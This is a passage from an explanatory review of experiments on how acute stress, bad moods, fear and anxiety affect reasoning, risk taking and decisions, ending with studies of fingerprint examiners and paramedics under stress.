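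Cortisol may also make it harder for people to notice their mistakes. In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, 46 men took either 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone or a placebo before a perceptual task. The drug impaired their metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own performance, without making them worse at the task or causing them to feel stressed. If two people each get 75 out of 100 answers right, the one with better metacognition is more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones, so she has a better idea of which to check again.

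Such a loss might help explain the bat-and-ball results. Many people answer ten cents because they don't suspect it is wrong, though they could work out the correct price if they did. But the metacognition experiment used a perceptual task, so the connection with reasoning is a guess. It was also a drug study in a small group of men, with the same limits as the other drug study.

### Judgement, logic and intelligence tests

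An experiment with a real stressor produced the opposite result. Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, put 61 students through a group version of the Trier test, while 58 others read a scientific article aloud and did arithmetic without anyone judging them. After about 15 minutes of filler questionnaires, everyone took a long test of everyday decision-making. Some questions asked people to judge how likely an event was, or how much they knew. Others tested whether people gave the same answer when the wording emphasised a choice's benefits as when it emphasised its drawbacks. For example, someone who would buy meat labelled 80% lean but refuse the same meat labelled 20% fat would lose marks.

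The stressed students scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the unstressed group (range 0.03 to 0.79). On a scale where the unstressed group averaged 100, they averaged 106. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.038), so it is about as fragile as the one for cortisol and the reflection test. The stressed students' scores also varied more, so stress may have helped some of them much more than others and may have harmed a few.

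Among the stressed students, those whose cortisol rose more made better decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cortisol makes people less thoughtful. The adrenal glands also release DHEA (dehydroepiandrosterone) during stress, and when the analysis included both hormones, only DHEA predicted performance. A cortisol pill does not reproduce this release of DHEA, so the two findings could both be correct if DHEA, or something that accompanies it, protects people against the effects of cortisol. The evidence for this is only a correlation, because nobody in the experiment took DHEA as a drug. It is equally possible that one or both results arose by chance.

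Stress may also affect anchoring, the tendency to start from a number that comes to mind and adjust it too little. For example, people asked for the boiling point of water at the top of Everest may start from 100°C and adjust down only to 90°C, although the answer is about 70°C. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes between a challenge state, in which people believe they can cope with a demanding situation, and a threat state, in which they feel that the demands exceed what they can manage. The experimenters randomly assigned volunteers to receive positive or negative social feedback to bring about one state or the other. The threatened volunteers adjusted less from their starting points than the challenged ones.

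Stopping too soon after a first guess resembles answering before seeing all the options. The experiment also suggests that a demand can affect two people differently if only one of them feels able to meet it. This might explain some of the disagreement between laboratories, since a panel that one student finds humiliating may motivate another. As with the inverted U, though, experimenters would have to decide beforehand who counts as threatened.

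Logic problems also test whether people think past the obvious answer. In a syllogism problem, people are given two statements and a conclusion, and they judge whether the conclusion follows. In "All fish can swim; salmon can swim; therefore salmon are fish", the conclusion does not follow, because the first two statements would also be true if salmon were some other swimming animal. Many people accept the argument because they know that salmon are fish, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

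In *Dissociable Neural Systems Underwrite Logical Reasoning in the Context of Induced Emotions*, people looked at pictures chosen to change how they felt before they judged logical arguments. The 13 people analysed made more mistakes when an argument's logic conflicted with their beliefs. After emotional pictures, their answers to these problems tended to be no better than guessing, but the difference from neutral pictures was not significant (p = 0.081). Pleasant pictures had much the same effect as unpleasant ones, so if the tendency is real, the cause may be distraction or excitement rather than distress. Looking at pictures is also much milder than a hostile interview, so the experiment provides little evidence about belief bias under acute stress.

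Intelligence tests contain many problems that require several steps of reasoning. Akan and colleagues found that ice water did not significantly change men's IQ test scores, but their experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop.

There is much less evidence on how stress affects reasoning and choices than on how it affects memory. The studies using Keinan's analogies, the packing problems, the test of everyday decisions and the IQ test had about 300 participants between them, less than a quarter of the number behind the working-memory average that Shields and colleagues calculated. Each used a different task, and their results differ in direction, so averaging them would mean little. We would learn more about stress and reasoning from a single preregistered experiment with 400 people in each group, some of them facing a deadline, than from all of these studies together.

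### Taking risks and making mistakes

A larger body of research concerns choices between gambles. Starcke and Brand pooled it in a 2016 meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty, with 32 datasets and 1,829 participants. Overall, stressed people made slightly riskier, more reward-seeking and less advantageous choices (d = 0.17). The effect was 0.26 in tasks where seeking rewards and taking risks is a losing strategy, and practically zero in other tasks.

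In the Game of Dice Task, players bet on the result of a die, choosing either a single number or a group of numbers. If a bet on one number wins or loses €1,000, it loses an average of €667 per throw, because the number comes up one time in six. If a bet on any of four numbers wins or loses €100, it gains an average of €33, because one of the four comes up two times in three. Researchers therefore count riskier choices as poorer ones. *Stress effects on framed decisions* reports that the same team saw riskier play in a series of studies in which psychosocial stress raised cortisol.

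*Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues, 2017) describes two mechanisms that Starcke and Brand proposed. Stress may change the release of dopamine so that people give more weight to large, immediate rewards and less to possible losses. It may also weaken the prefrontal cortex, so that people decide unsystematically without considering all their options. The second mechanism matches what Keinan observed directly. The meta-analysis cannot show which mechanism is responsible, because both would lead people to bet on a single number too often.

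In many other choices, taking a risk is not a mistake. Someone who turns down a coin toss for €100 and takes €40 for certain gives up €10 on average, but she may have good reasons to want the certainty. If stress makes her prefer the coin toss, her preference has changed, but her reasoning may be as good as before. A loss of accuracy would mean that she misjudged the odds, overlooked an option or chose something she did not want. Measures of risk taking often fail to distinguish changes in preference from losses of accuracy.

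Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, designed an experiment to separate them. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and tested 194 students, half of whom took a group version of the Trier test. About 35 minutes after the test began, when cortisol should be near its peak, all the students made 20 choices between pairs of coin tosses. In the first list of ten choices, the safer toss always paid 30 or 50 tokens. The riskier one paid 5 tokens on heads and from 60 to 220 on tails, depending on the choice. The second list worked the same way with slightly different amounts. The choices appeared one at a time in random order, and one, picked at random, counted for real money.

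A person who cares only about the average payment should switch to the riskier toss in the first list when tails pays 80 tokens. A cautious person might wait until it pays 140, and neither is wrong. But someone who takes the risky toss at 80 and refuses it at 90 has turned down a better version of a gamble she had already accepted. Parslow and Rose counted these reversals as errors, so they could identify mistakes without knowing how much risk a person likes.

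Errors can look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose a very cautious student would choose the safer toss 18 times out of 20. If stress makes her pick the wrong option on a fifth of her choices, she will choose the safer toss about 15 times, and a researcher who counts only safe choices will conclude that stress has made her bolder. A student who cares only about average payments would choose the safer toss seven times. The same error rate would raise that to about eight, so he would seem more cautious under stress.

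Stress had no significant effect on either measure. The stressed students chose the safer toss 13.2 times on average and the others 12.7 times (p = 0.30). The stressed students made an average of 1.6 reversals, compared with 2.0 in the unstressed group (p = 0.22), so stress is unlikely to have increased these errors by more than about 0.1 standard deviations. This is fairly strong evidence against a substantial loss of accuracy on a simple task without a deadline. However, only about 53% of the stressed students showed a clear rise in cortisol, a lower share than usual, although the group as a whole reported feeling worse.

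The students had also taken a version of the cognitive reflection test before the stressor. Those with lower scores made more reversals, as the researchers expected, but stress did not affect them more than the others. In the research on planning, by contrast, stress did the most harm to people with little working memory to spare. Parslow and Rose deliberately kept the coin tosses simple, so the task may not have been demanding enough for such differences to matter.

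They also reviewed 16 earlier experiments on stress and risk. Eight found more risk taking in at least some participants, six found less, and 15 found no effect in at least one group or type of choice. Only two discussed the problem of errors, and neither fully solved it. The largest, with 352 people, found greater risk taking directly after the stressor but not later. Another found that people were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after stress and took more risks after 28 minutes, but it had only 40 participants. Starcke and Brand had found no significant effect of timing across studies.

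*Cortisol meets GARP* measured consistency differently, using the generalized axiom of revealed preference, an economists' rule for telling whether a person's choices fit together. Suppose a shopper buys three apples and an orange when she could have afforded one apple and three oranges. If prices change and she then buys one apple and three oranges, even though three apples and an orange would cost less, no stable set of preferences can explain both purchases. In the first of the paper's two experiments, volunteers endured painful cold and then waited 20 minutes for their cortisol to peak. They had more cortisol than the comparison group, but their choices were just as consistent.

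These null results apply to choices in which all the relevant facts are on the screen and people need only know what they want. The bat-and-ball question also has a correct answer, and a person can be perfectly consistent while getting it wrong every time.

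## Bad moods and distressing subject matter

Facing a hostile panel or putting a hand in ice water usually raises cortisol as well as making people miserable. People can also feel bad without a full stress response, for example after disappointing news or a sad film. Psychologists have tested whether a bad mood alone makes people reason less well.

Jung, Wranke and colleagues (2014), in *How emotions affect logical reasoning*, used disappointing news to induce bad moods. In one experiment, 30 students took a short intelligence test in three groups of ten. The first group got very hard questions and then heard that they had done worse than the average student. The second got moderately hard questions and heard that they were average, and the third got easy questions and heard that they were above average. The feedback depended only on the group, so even a student who solved the hard questions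 heard that she had done badly.

Each student then judged whether 48 short arguments were valid. One had the premises that people who perform poorly are angry and that a certain person was not angry, and the valid conclusion that this person had not performed poorly. If the person had been angry, it would not follow that he had performed poorly, because he might have been angry about something else. Half of the conclusions were valid, so someone who guessed would get about half of them wrong.

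The students who thought they were average got 31% of the arguments wrong, or about 15 of the 48. The praised students got 40% wrong and the criticised students 45%, which is not much better than guessing. The difference between the criticised group and the average group was significant, at about 1.2 standard deviations. But with ten people in each group, no difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations could have been significant, and the scores are compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.2 to 2.1.

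A bad mood may not have caused the mistakes. The criticised students had just struggled with the hardest questions, so they may have been more tired than the others. People who are told they are bad at reasoning may also make less effort on the next reasoning task, whatever their mood. In this experiment, the students mainly lost pleasant feelings, such as pride or inspiration, and their unpleasant feelings did not rise significantly.

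### Looking for cases that fit

Jung and colleagues put another 30 students through the same procedure and then gave them the Wason selection task. In the classic version, a person sees four cards marked A, D, 2 and 3. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the person must choose which to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The right choice is A and 3. A vowel on the back of the 3 would break the rule, whereas nothing on the back of the 2 could break it. Most people choose A and 2, because they look for cards that fit the rule and forget to look for ones that would break it.

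The students solved only 5% of these problems, too few for a useful comparison of correct answers. Jung and colleagues therefore gave a point for each of the two correct cards and took one away for each wrong card, so a perfect answer scored 2 and the common wrong pair scored 0. The average group scored 0.64, the praised group 0.43 and the criticised group −0.03. The criticised students also chose the common wrong pair more often than the others.

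Oaksford, Morris and colleagues (1996), in *Mood, reasoning, and central executive processes*, had already found this in an easier version of the task, with a rule about what people are allowed to do. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. After a mood induction, however, people looked for cases that fit the rule instead of the violations they would normally look for. Since people usually do well on this version, a bad mood has more room to lower their scores than it had in Jung and colleagues' experiment.

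Good moods impaired reasoning just as bad ones did. People whose mood the experimenters had not altered also made these mistakes if they had to do a second, distracting task at the same time. Oaksford and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, can impair reasoning by using up some of the attention that a problem needs. The praised students in Jung and colleagues' experiments also scored below the average group, though not by enough to rule out chance.

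### The case for sadness

The psychologist Joseph Forgas has long argued that mild sadness can make people think better. On his account, people in a good mood rely more on what they already believe, while a low mood makes them pay closer attention to what is in front of them. *Can Sadness Be Good for You?* (2014) presents this as an adaptation in which sadness triggers ways of thinking that suit demanding social situations, while good moods remain useful for creativity, flexibility and cooperation.

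Lies are a good test of this idea because inattentive listeners tend to believe them. In *On being happy and gullible* (2008), Forgas and East found that a negative mood made people more sceptical and better at detecting deception, while a positive mood did the reverse. *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?* reviews experiments that found the same pattern on several other tasks. For instance, people in a negative mood were less likely to accept misleading information or to see meaning in random material. Forgas restricts the claim to situations that require close attention to the information given. His more recent chapter, *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, extends the argument to decisions about whom to trust, and again concentrates on mild feelings.

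*The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* gives a more detailed reason to expect the effect. Listeners detect lies better when they concentrate on what the speaker says, although many people think liars give themselves away by how they look and move. If sad people analyse the content of a message while happy people rely on conspicuous cues, sad people should be better at recognising both true and false statements.

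The true statements matter because a more suspicious viewer catches more liars even if she is no better at telling them from honest people. Suppose that ten people lie and ten tell the truth. A viewer in an ordinary mood accuses five of the liars and three of the honest people, so 12 of her 20 judgements are right. A sadder viewer accuses seven liars and five honest people. She catches two more liars but also wrongly accuses two more honest people, so she is still right 12 times out of 20. Sadness has improved her judgement only if the extra liars she catches outnumber the extra honest people she accuses.

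The comparison group also matters. In an experiment with 208 people, happy interviewers were significantly less likely than sad ones to detect deception. Without a group in a neutral mood, this could mean that sadness improves detection, that happiness impairs it, or both. Judging whether distress is a concern requires comparing sad people with people in a neutral mood.

Sadness may help people detect lies and still make logic problems harder. Noticing that a story is inconsistent may only require attention, whereas the arguments Jung and colleagues used require a person to hold two statements in mind and work out what follows. A sad person could be more willing to examine details but have less working memory left for combining them. This is speculative, though some evidence on planning fits it. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* (Robinson, Vytal and colleagues, 2013) reports that sad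 moods impair performance on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people work out how many moves it takes to make two patterns identical. People have to imagine each move and remember where it leads, so looking harder at the patterns is not enough to solve it.

### Anger and fear are different

Averaging over all unpleasant feelings can hide an effect that only one of them has. *Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, 1994) found that angry people judged others more by stereotypes than sad people did. The sad people did not differ from people in a neutral mood, so this experiment gives no sign that sadness harms or improves judgement. Combining the angry and sad people into a single "negative mood" group might have made the result look like a moderate effect of feeling bad in general.

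In two further experiments on persuasion in the same work, people read arguments for unpopular positions, and those who were angry were influenced more by the credibility of the person making the argument. Relying on credibility is a shortcut that can be sensible when the expert is right and the reader has little time, but it is a poor way to catch an expert's mistake.

The differences make sense if each emotion prepares people for a different kind of trouble. An angry person usually believes that somebody has done wrong and may feel no need to look further. A frightened person does not yet know what will happen and watches for signs of danger. A sad person has often lost something already and has less reason to hurry. Emotions can also change what people want. *All Negative Moods are Not equal* points out that people who feel bad become more concerned with feeling better, which could influence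 a choice even if they process the information as thoroughly as usual. The paper also records a dispute over whether anxiety and sadness make people less systematic.

Thinking more carefully does not protect people from every bias, either. Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000), in *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*, discuss sadness and anchoring on a first number, drawing on an explanation called selective accessibility. Someone asked whether the Danube is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres may think of all the countries it crosses, and these thoughts then push her estimate too high (the river is about 2,850 kilometres long). If she thinks harder, she may come up with more facts that seem to support a large number. Sadness could therefore make anchoring worse by making people think more carefully, which is also why it helps them notice lies.

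Fear and social stress also seem to affect risk taking differently, so an experiment on one kind of distress is weak evidence about another. Robinson and colleagues report that people waiting for a shock make more cautious bets when they know the odds, whereas Starcke and Brand found slightly riskier choices on average in their meta-analysis of stress.

### Waiting for a shock

Fear has the best experimental evidence of the three, because researchers can switch it on and off during a task. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* (Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues, 2013) tested 24 healthy adults on the n-back task in short blocks that alternated between threat of shock and safety. Each person received 12 very uncomfortable but bearable shocks per session. They had to remember letters on one day and the position of a star on another, in both cases from one, two or three steps back.

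Anxiety ratings rose from about 2 to more than 5 under threat. When the task used letters, threat lowered accuracy in the 1-back and 2-back but not in the 3-back, where people did slightly better if anything. When the task used positions, threat lowered accuracy at every level. Reaction times did not change, so people were not less accurate because they were answering faster.

The result for letters is the reverse of what Shields and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, where stress impaired performance most on demanding tasks. Vytal and colleagues propose that worry is largely inner speech and uses some of the same resources as remembering letters, so a hard task leaves less room for worry than an easy one. In support of this, people blinked less strongly at sudden noises as the task became harder, which suggests that they were less afraid. Most of the stress experiments tested people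 after the stress, so the two sets of results may describe different processes.

The results for remembering positions fit this explanation less well. The harder versions calmed people as much as the harder letter tasks did, but threat still lowered scores on them. Vytal and colleagues suggest that a frightened person keeps watching for danger, which competes with keeping track of places even when there is no room for worry. They had predicted the whole pattern, partly because they had already found the letter result in an earlier experiment with almost the same procedure. The letter result has therefore been replicated, but only by the same laboratory.

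Some other experiments find no impairment. In *Facing successfully high mental workload and stressors*, 20 people doing the 2-back were right 78.7% of the time when safe and 78.1% when under threat of unpredictable, unpleasant sounds. Robinson and colleagues mention another experiment in which threat of shock did not impair the 2-back with letters, and one in which it did not change digit span, which agrees with the evidence that stress does not impair the simple storage of a list. *The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval* reports that threat has consistently impaired n-back performance, but warns that the finding may not extend to other tests of short-term memory. It also notes that the n-back measures differences between individuals unreliably. This is more a reason to distrust the correlations of about −0.4 that Vytal and colleagues found between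 people's fear and their loss of accuracy than to distrust the average loss.

Robinson and colleagues also tested people under threat of shock on the Tower of London puzzle, which is closer to ordinary problem solving than the n-back. People solved 72% of the two-move problems when they were safe and 73% under threat. On the hardest problems, which took five moves, they solved 28% when safe and 32% under threat. They took about the same time in both conditions. The result is reassuring about fear, particularly since sad moods impair performance on the same puzzle, but it comes from a single data set that the team had not previously published.

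Being afraid while reading may affect what people remember later. *Independent replications reveal anterior and posterior cingulate cortex activation underlying state anxiety-attenuated face encoding* repeated an earlier experiment with 92 people, who learned faces either while safe or while waiting for a shock. As before, people were worse at recognising faces they had learned under threat, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.042). According to Robinson and colleagues, experiments with word lists have mostly found the opposite, so the effect may depend on the material.

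### A threat that never arrives

*When Threat Comes from Within* (Fournier, Pardon Tommasini and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent experiments that did without shocks. Students explored a virtual mansion and learned that a friendly host might appear in rooms of one colour. In rooms of a second colour, a hostile man might burst in and scream, and in rooms of a third, a polite thief might steal all the points they had earned. Students met each of the three once in practice, but nobody appeared during the main task, so any effect had to come from expecting them.

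In each room, the students memorised a series of letters and, after each letter, judged whether numbers were odd or even. The first experiment used five letters, each followed by two numbers, and the second used six letters, each followed by three numbers. Fournier and colleagues analysed 40 students in each experiment, after excluding 12 others who had made too many mistakes on the numbers.

The students remembered fewer letters in the threatening rooms. According to the combined analysis, someone who recalled 85% of the letters in the friendly rooms would recall about 81% where the screaming man might appear and 83% where the thief might. Someone who recalled 67% in the friendly rooms would recall about 61% and 63%. Fournier and colleagues call the effects modest and suggest that they may be close to the largest that anticipation can produce without an actual threat.

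There was no sign that the harder version protected people, although it might have been expected to if demanding tasks crowd out worry. But the second experiment differed from the first only in having one more letter and one more number between letters, and with 40 students in each, the comparison could have missed a moderate change. Unlike the n-back, these tasks require frequent switching between silently repeating letters and judging numbers, and each switch may give a worried person another chance to think about the man who screams.

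The students also filled in a questionnaire about how much they worry in daily life. The thief made habitual worriers lose more letters than other students, but the screaming man did not. In the easier experiment, the threats distracted worriers from the number judgements less than they distracted other students. Fournier and colleagues suggest that anxious people can suppress a threat while the task is manageable, and that the thief was harder to ignore because the consequences of his visit were less certain. They proposed both ideas after seeing the results, and neither explains why the same people could resist one threat in one task but not in another.

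### People who are often anxious

Experiments that threaten people with shocks show what anxiety does to them, because the same people do the task with and without the threat. Comparing anxious people with calm ones shows instead how the two groups differ. *Anxiety and Working Memory*, the supplement to a 2016 meta-analysis by Moran, covers 177 samples with 22,061 people who had an anxiety disorder or had filled in a questionnaire about their anxiety. When an experiment also manipulated people's state, Moran used only the scores from the ordinary condition, so the figures describe anxious people under normal laboratory conditions.

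Moran found, after removing 20 extreme results, that anxious people scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations lower on working memory (interval 0.26 to 0.36). The deficit was 0.37 for patients with a diagnosis and 0.25 for other anxious people. It was 0.24 in samples where researchers asked people how anxious they generally are, and 0.21 where they asked how anxious people felt at the time. The 0.21 figure comes from only 11 samples and does not measure the effect of making someone anxious, because people who feel nervous during a test are often nervous in general.

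Selective publication probably does not explain the deficit, because the average was slightly larger in unpublished theses (0.33) than in journal articles (0.30). The cause is unclear. Anxiety may take up working memory, people who find it hard to keep things in mind may have more to worry about, or poor sleep may cause both problems. The deficit also seems to differ from the effect of acute stress, because anxious people did worse even on simple span tasks (by 0.30), whereas acute stress hardly affected digit repetition in Dang's reanalysis.

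*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control*, published later, pooled 58 studies with 8,292 people and found a larger deficit, 0.58, in the ability to direct attention. The deficit was in efficiency, meaning the time or effort people need, not in the quality of the result. It affected switching and ignoring distractions but not updating. Anxious people may therefore reach the same answers as others if they have enough time, at least on tasks of this kind. For example, a worried accountant who checks each column twice can produce accounts as accurate as a calm colleague's, but will finish fewer in a day.

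Neither meta-analysis can show what happens when an anxious person becomes more frightened. The deficits of people with an anxious temperament might add to the losses under threat, or people used to feeling anxious might be less affected by a little more anxiety. The mixed results for Fournier and colleagues' worriers don't show which happens.

### When the problem itself is upsetting

In all these experiments, people were upset about something other than the problem they were solving. Integral affect comes from the problem itself. A person who has to reason about a disease that killed a relative, for example, cannot ignore the upsetting part without ignoring the problem.

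According to Jung and colleagues' summary of earlier research, Blanchette and Richards (2004) found that people reasoned less logically about emotional statements than about neutral ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. The difference may not be due to emotion alone, because people also know different things about cancer and carpentry, for example, and may hold stronger beliefs about one of them.

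Blanchette and Richards met this objection by conditioning people to associate neutral words and invented words with emotions. Conditioning means repeatedly presenting a word with something pleasant or unpleasant until the word alone produces some of the same feeling. People then gave fewer logically valid answers when reasoning about sentences containing these words than about sentences containing words with no such associations. This is good evidence that the feeling itself can impair reasoning, since people have no prior knowledge or opinions about an invented word. Blanchette later tested whether emotion makes people interpret "if" differently and found no support for this. Limited working memory remains a plausible explanation.

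People's own fear can instead improve their reasoning about the subject they fear. After the London bombings of July 2005, Blanchette and colleagues (2007) gave people logical problems, some of them related to the attacks. According to Jung and colleagues, fearful people gave more correct answers to the fear-related problems than people who reported less fear. If fear simply used up working memory, the fearful people should have done worse.

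The researchers could not assign people to be afraid of terrorism, so the fearful group may have differed in other ways, such as following the news more closely or having spent the previous weeks thinking through similar questions. Someone who has often wondered whether an abandoned bag is a bomb, for example, has already practised the distinction that the logic problem requires. But an experiment by Chang and Wilson (2004), which Jung and colleagues also describe, found a similar effect. People who had recalled being cheated did better on a reasoning task that required them to detect cheats. Recalling someone's generosity did not help people detect generous behaviour, so a memory that matches the problem does not always improve reasoning.

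Jung and colleagues found no such benefit. They gave 48 arguments to nine students with a spider phobia and seven without. A third of the arguments were about spiders, a third were about other unpleasant subjects, such as force-feeding people with anorexia, and the rest were neutral.

| Students | Neutral arguments wrong | Unpleasant arguments wrong | Spider arguments wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With spider phobia | 36.8% | 34.7% | 43.1% |
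| Without spider phobia | 22.3% | 33.9% | 28.6% |

Jung and colleagues concluded that thinking about spiders impairs the reasoning of people with a spider phobia, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Students with and without the phobia both made 6.25 percentage points more mistakes on spider arguments than on neutral ones, or one extra mistake per 16 arguments. The groups differed because only the students without the phobia had trouble with the other unpleasant arguments. The spider arguments may simply have been harder. They were built from only four statements about spiders, so one confusing statement would affect a quarter of the answers.

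The experiment on exams was larger, with 17 women who had severe exam anxiety and 17 who had little. Both groups made more mistakes on arguments about exams (45%) than on neutral ones (38%), and exam anxiety made no detectable difference to this gap. Jung and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because nearly all students find exams worrying, but the arguments about exams may also just have been harder. On arguments about other distressing subjects, including miscarriage and breast cancer, the women made about as many mistakes as on neutral ones. In the experiment with false test results, students made slightly fewer mistakes on unpleasant arguments (36%) than on neutral ones (39%).

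It is sad to read that a person with breast cancer has lumps in her breasts, but a student can judge the logic of the sentence without dwelling on it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well people reason about a detailed account of someone's suffering, or about a problem whose answer they dread. A meta-analysis of 165 working memory studies with 7,433 people also found mostly negligible or small differences between how well people remember and use emotional and neutral information.

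Fear may affect the kind of mistakes people make more than the number. Jung and colleagues describe an experiment by Smeets, de Jong and Mayer (2000), in which people with severe anxiety about their health did the Wason task with rules about symptoms and illnesses. They tended to pick the cards that could confirm the illness and neglect those that could rule it out. People without this anxiety did not. In another experiment, people with a spider phobia showed a similar pattern. They tried to confirm rules about danger and disprove rules about safety. In a third, however, people with and without health anxiety reasoned about threats in much the same way.

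Checking for danger first is often sensible, because a needless visit to the doctor does less harm than an untreated illness. It becomes an error when the aim is to judge how likely the illness is. Someone with a headache who considers only the evidence for a brain tumour will overestimate the risk, and taking longer will not correct the estimate if they spend the extra time looking for more of the same evidence.

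## Trained professionals under stress

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or other volunteers doing a task that was new to them. A professional may have made the same kind of judgement thousands of times, and that practice might keep the judgement accurate under stress. Or it might protect only the steps the professional has practised and leave the others as vulnerable to stress as a student's. Researchers have tested fingerprint examiners, paramedics and police officers under stress, and two economists have examined whether disappointment affects the sentences judges give.

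### Comparing fingerprints

A fingerprint examiner compares an often smudged or incomplete mark from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person. The examiner may conclude that both came from the same finger (an identification), that they did not (an exclusion), or that there is too little detail to decide (inconclusive). In real cases nobody knows the right answer for certain, but researchers can test examiners on pairs of prints whose origin is known.

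In *The possible impact of stress on forensic decision-making*, Almazrouei, Dror and Morgan (2023) report one of the first experiments on how stress affects these decisions. They tested working examiners and novices, the latter of whom they recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. Each examiner judged six pairs of prints.

The pandemic prevented Almazrouei, Morgan and Dror (2022) from meeting their volunteers, so they developed a stressor that works over the internet. *A method to induce stress in human subjects in online research environments* describes a test of it on 118 members of the public. The stressed group answered three blocks of eight arithmetic and general knowledge questions, with a time limit on each. A wrong answer immediately brought up a red message, while a right answer produced only a grey "OK". Anyone who got three or fewer right in a block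 was then shown how badly they had done compared with other people. In each block, at least two thirds of the group scored that low. The control group answered similar questions with no time limit and no feedback.

The procedure combines negative judgement with a lack of control, the combination that raised cortisol most in Dickerson and Kemeny's meta-analysis. Looking back, the stressed group rated its stress at 73 out of 100 and the control group at 31. The stressed group's anxiety was also about 1.2 standard deviations higher. The team had no physical measurements, so it is unclear how strongly people's bodies reacted.

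Almazrouei described the results of the fingerprint experiment in a 2023 podcast funded by the US National Institute of Justice. Stressed people correctly identified more of the pairs that came from the same finger. When the prints were very difficult, they answered "inconclusive" more often. The stressor also changed the novices' confidence and response times, but it affected the examiners' much less. The examiners spent almost five times as long on their judgements as the novices did. Almazrouei gave the direction of the stressor's effects but not their size, and called the findings exploratory, so the differences may be small.

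The results do not establish the podcast host's conclusion that stress improved performance. People who declare a match more readily will get more matching pairs right without being any better at comparing prints, just as more suspicious viewers catch more liars. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, 36 experts and 36 novices, none of them deliberately stressed, had 20 seconds to judge each pair of prints. Both groups recognised 71% of the 22 matching pairs. But of the 22 pairs that came from different fingers, the average novice wrongly declared a match for 11 (50%) and the average expert for about two (8.5%).

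Researchers use signal detection theory to separate accuracy from caution. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* applies it to 44 examiners and 44 novices who judged 24 very difficult pairs. The improvement Almazrouei reported was for matching pairs, so it does not show whether stressed people also made more false matches.

The increase in "inconclusive" answers is a change in caution, which Almazrouei regards as an improvement because an examiner who doesn't commit to an answer cannot accuse the wrong person. This is sensible if the examiners would otherwise have guessed. But if stressed examiners gave up on difficult pairs that they would normally have judged correctly, they lost useful evidence. Stress also doesn't seem to have made people consistently more or less cautious, since they made more identifications on some pairs but committed to an answer less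 often on the hardest.

Another possible explanation is that stress changed who finished the experiment. When the team first tried its stressor on the public, 11 people in the stressed group, about one in six, gave up partway through, compared with two in the control group. The people who persisted through the red messages may have been more conscientious than average. If the same thing happened in the fingerprint experiment, the stressed novices could have done better even if stress itself made no difference.

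### Examiners with stressful jobs

Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, studied stress that had built up over months. They asked 56 working examiners from laboratories across the United States to judge 14 borderline pairs of fingerprints. The examiners then saw two more marks, each revealed piece by piece in 13 steps, and made a new decision at every step. Examiners who need less evidence will declare a match after fewer pieces. The examiners also answered nine questions about their stress during the previous three months.

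Examiners who reported more stress made more identifications in their 40 decisions (r = 0.27, p = 0.047). The result only just reached significance, and the team did not correct for the number of correlations it tested. Stressed examiners also tended to have a stronger need for closure, which is a dislike of leaving questions open, and this trait predicted identifications slightly better than stress did (r = 0.31). The published correlations imply that, among examiners with the same need for closure, the correlation between stress and identifications would fall to about 0.18 and no longer be significant. Examiners who dislike uncertainty may therefore both find the job more stressful and make more identifications.

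In this experiment, both prints in each pair came from the same finger, so every identification was correct. Aggadi and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the extra identifications as a sign that stress makes examiners take more risks. Almazrouei also found more correct identifications under stress, but interpreted them as a sign of better judgement. Both interpretations are possible because neither result includes the rate of false matches. Aggadi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell skilled examiners from overconfident ones.

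The study left out pairs of fingerprints from different fingers partly because examiners so rarely declare a false match, in about 0.1% of decisions according to research cited in the paper. To have an 80% chance of detecting that stress had doubled this rate, an experimenter would need over 20,000 decisions about non-matching pairs from each group. A more practical approach would be to use very similar prints from different people and a short deadline. Experts made false matches 8.5% of the time when they had only 20 seconds, and a change in a rate that high would be much easier to detect.

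### Drug doses after an emergency

Paramedics sometimes have to work out a dose during an emergency. For example, a 14-kilogram child who needs 0.01 milligrams of a drug per kilogram should get 0.14 milligrams, which is 1.4 millilitres of a solution that contains 0.1 milligrams per millilitre. Each step is easy, but misplacing the decimal point by one place gives the child ten times the correct dose or a tenth of it.

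LeBlanc, MacDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Paramedic performance in calculating drug dosages following stressful scenarios*, gave 30 Canadian paramedics drug dosage calculations both in a quiet classroom and just after treating a simulated patient in a challenging emergency. They got 58% right in the classroom and 43% after the emergency. The reported intervals imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of stress on demanding working memory tasks.

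Treating the simulated patient took mental effort as well as being stressful, so some of this loss may have occurred because the paramedics were tired or still thinking about the case. An equally long but uneventful case would have been a better comparison. BestBETs' *Can paramedics’ accurately perform drug calculations?* points out that the paramedics did their calculations after the stressor rather than during it, so the effect could be larger in a real emergency.

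Qualified paramedics also did worryingly badly in the quiet classroom, where they got about two calculations in five wrong. BestBETs, which publishes short evidence reviews for emergency medicine, describes a similar result from North Carolina, where 109 paramedics averaged 51% on a ten-question test and said they rarely did such calculations at work. Paramedics may therefore have years of experience treating patients but very little practice at this kind of arithmetic, so the drop in scores under stress in LeBlanc and colleagues' experiment does not show that stress impairs skills professionals use every day.

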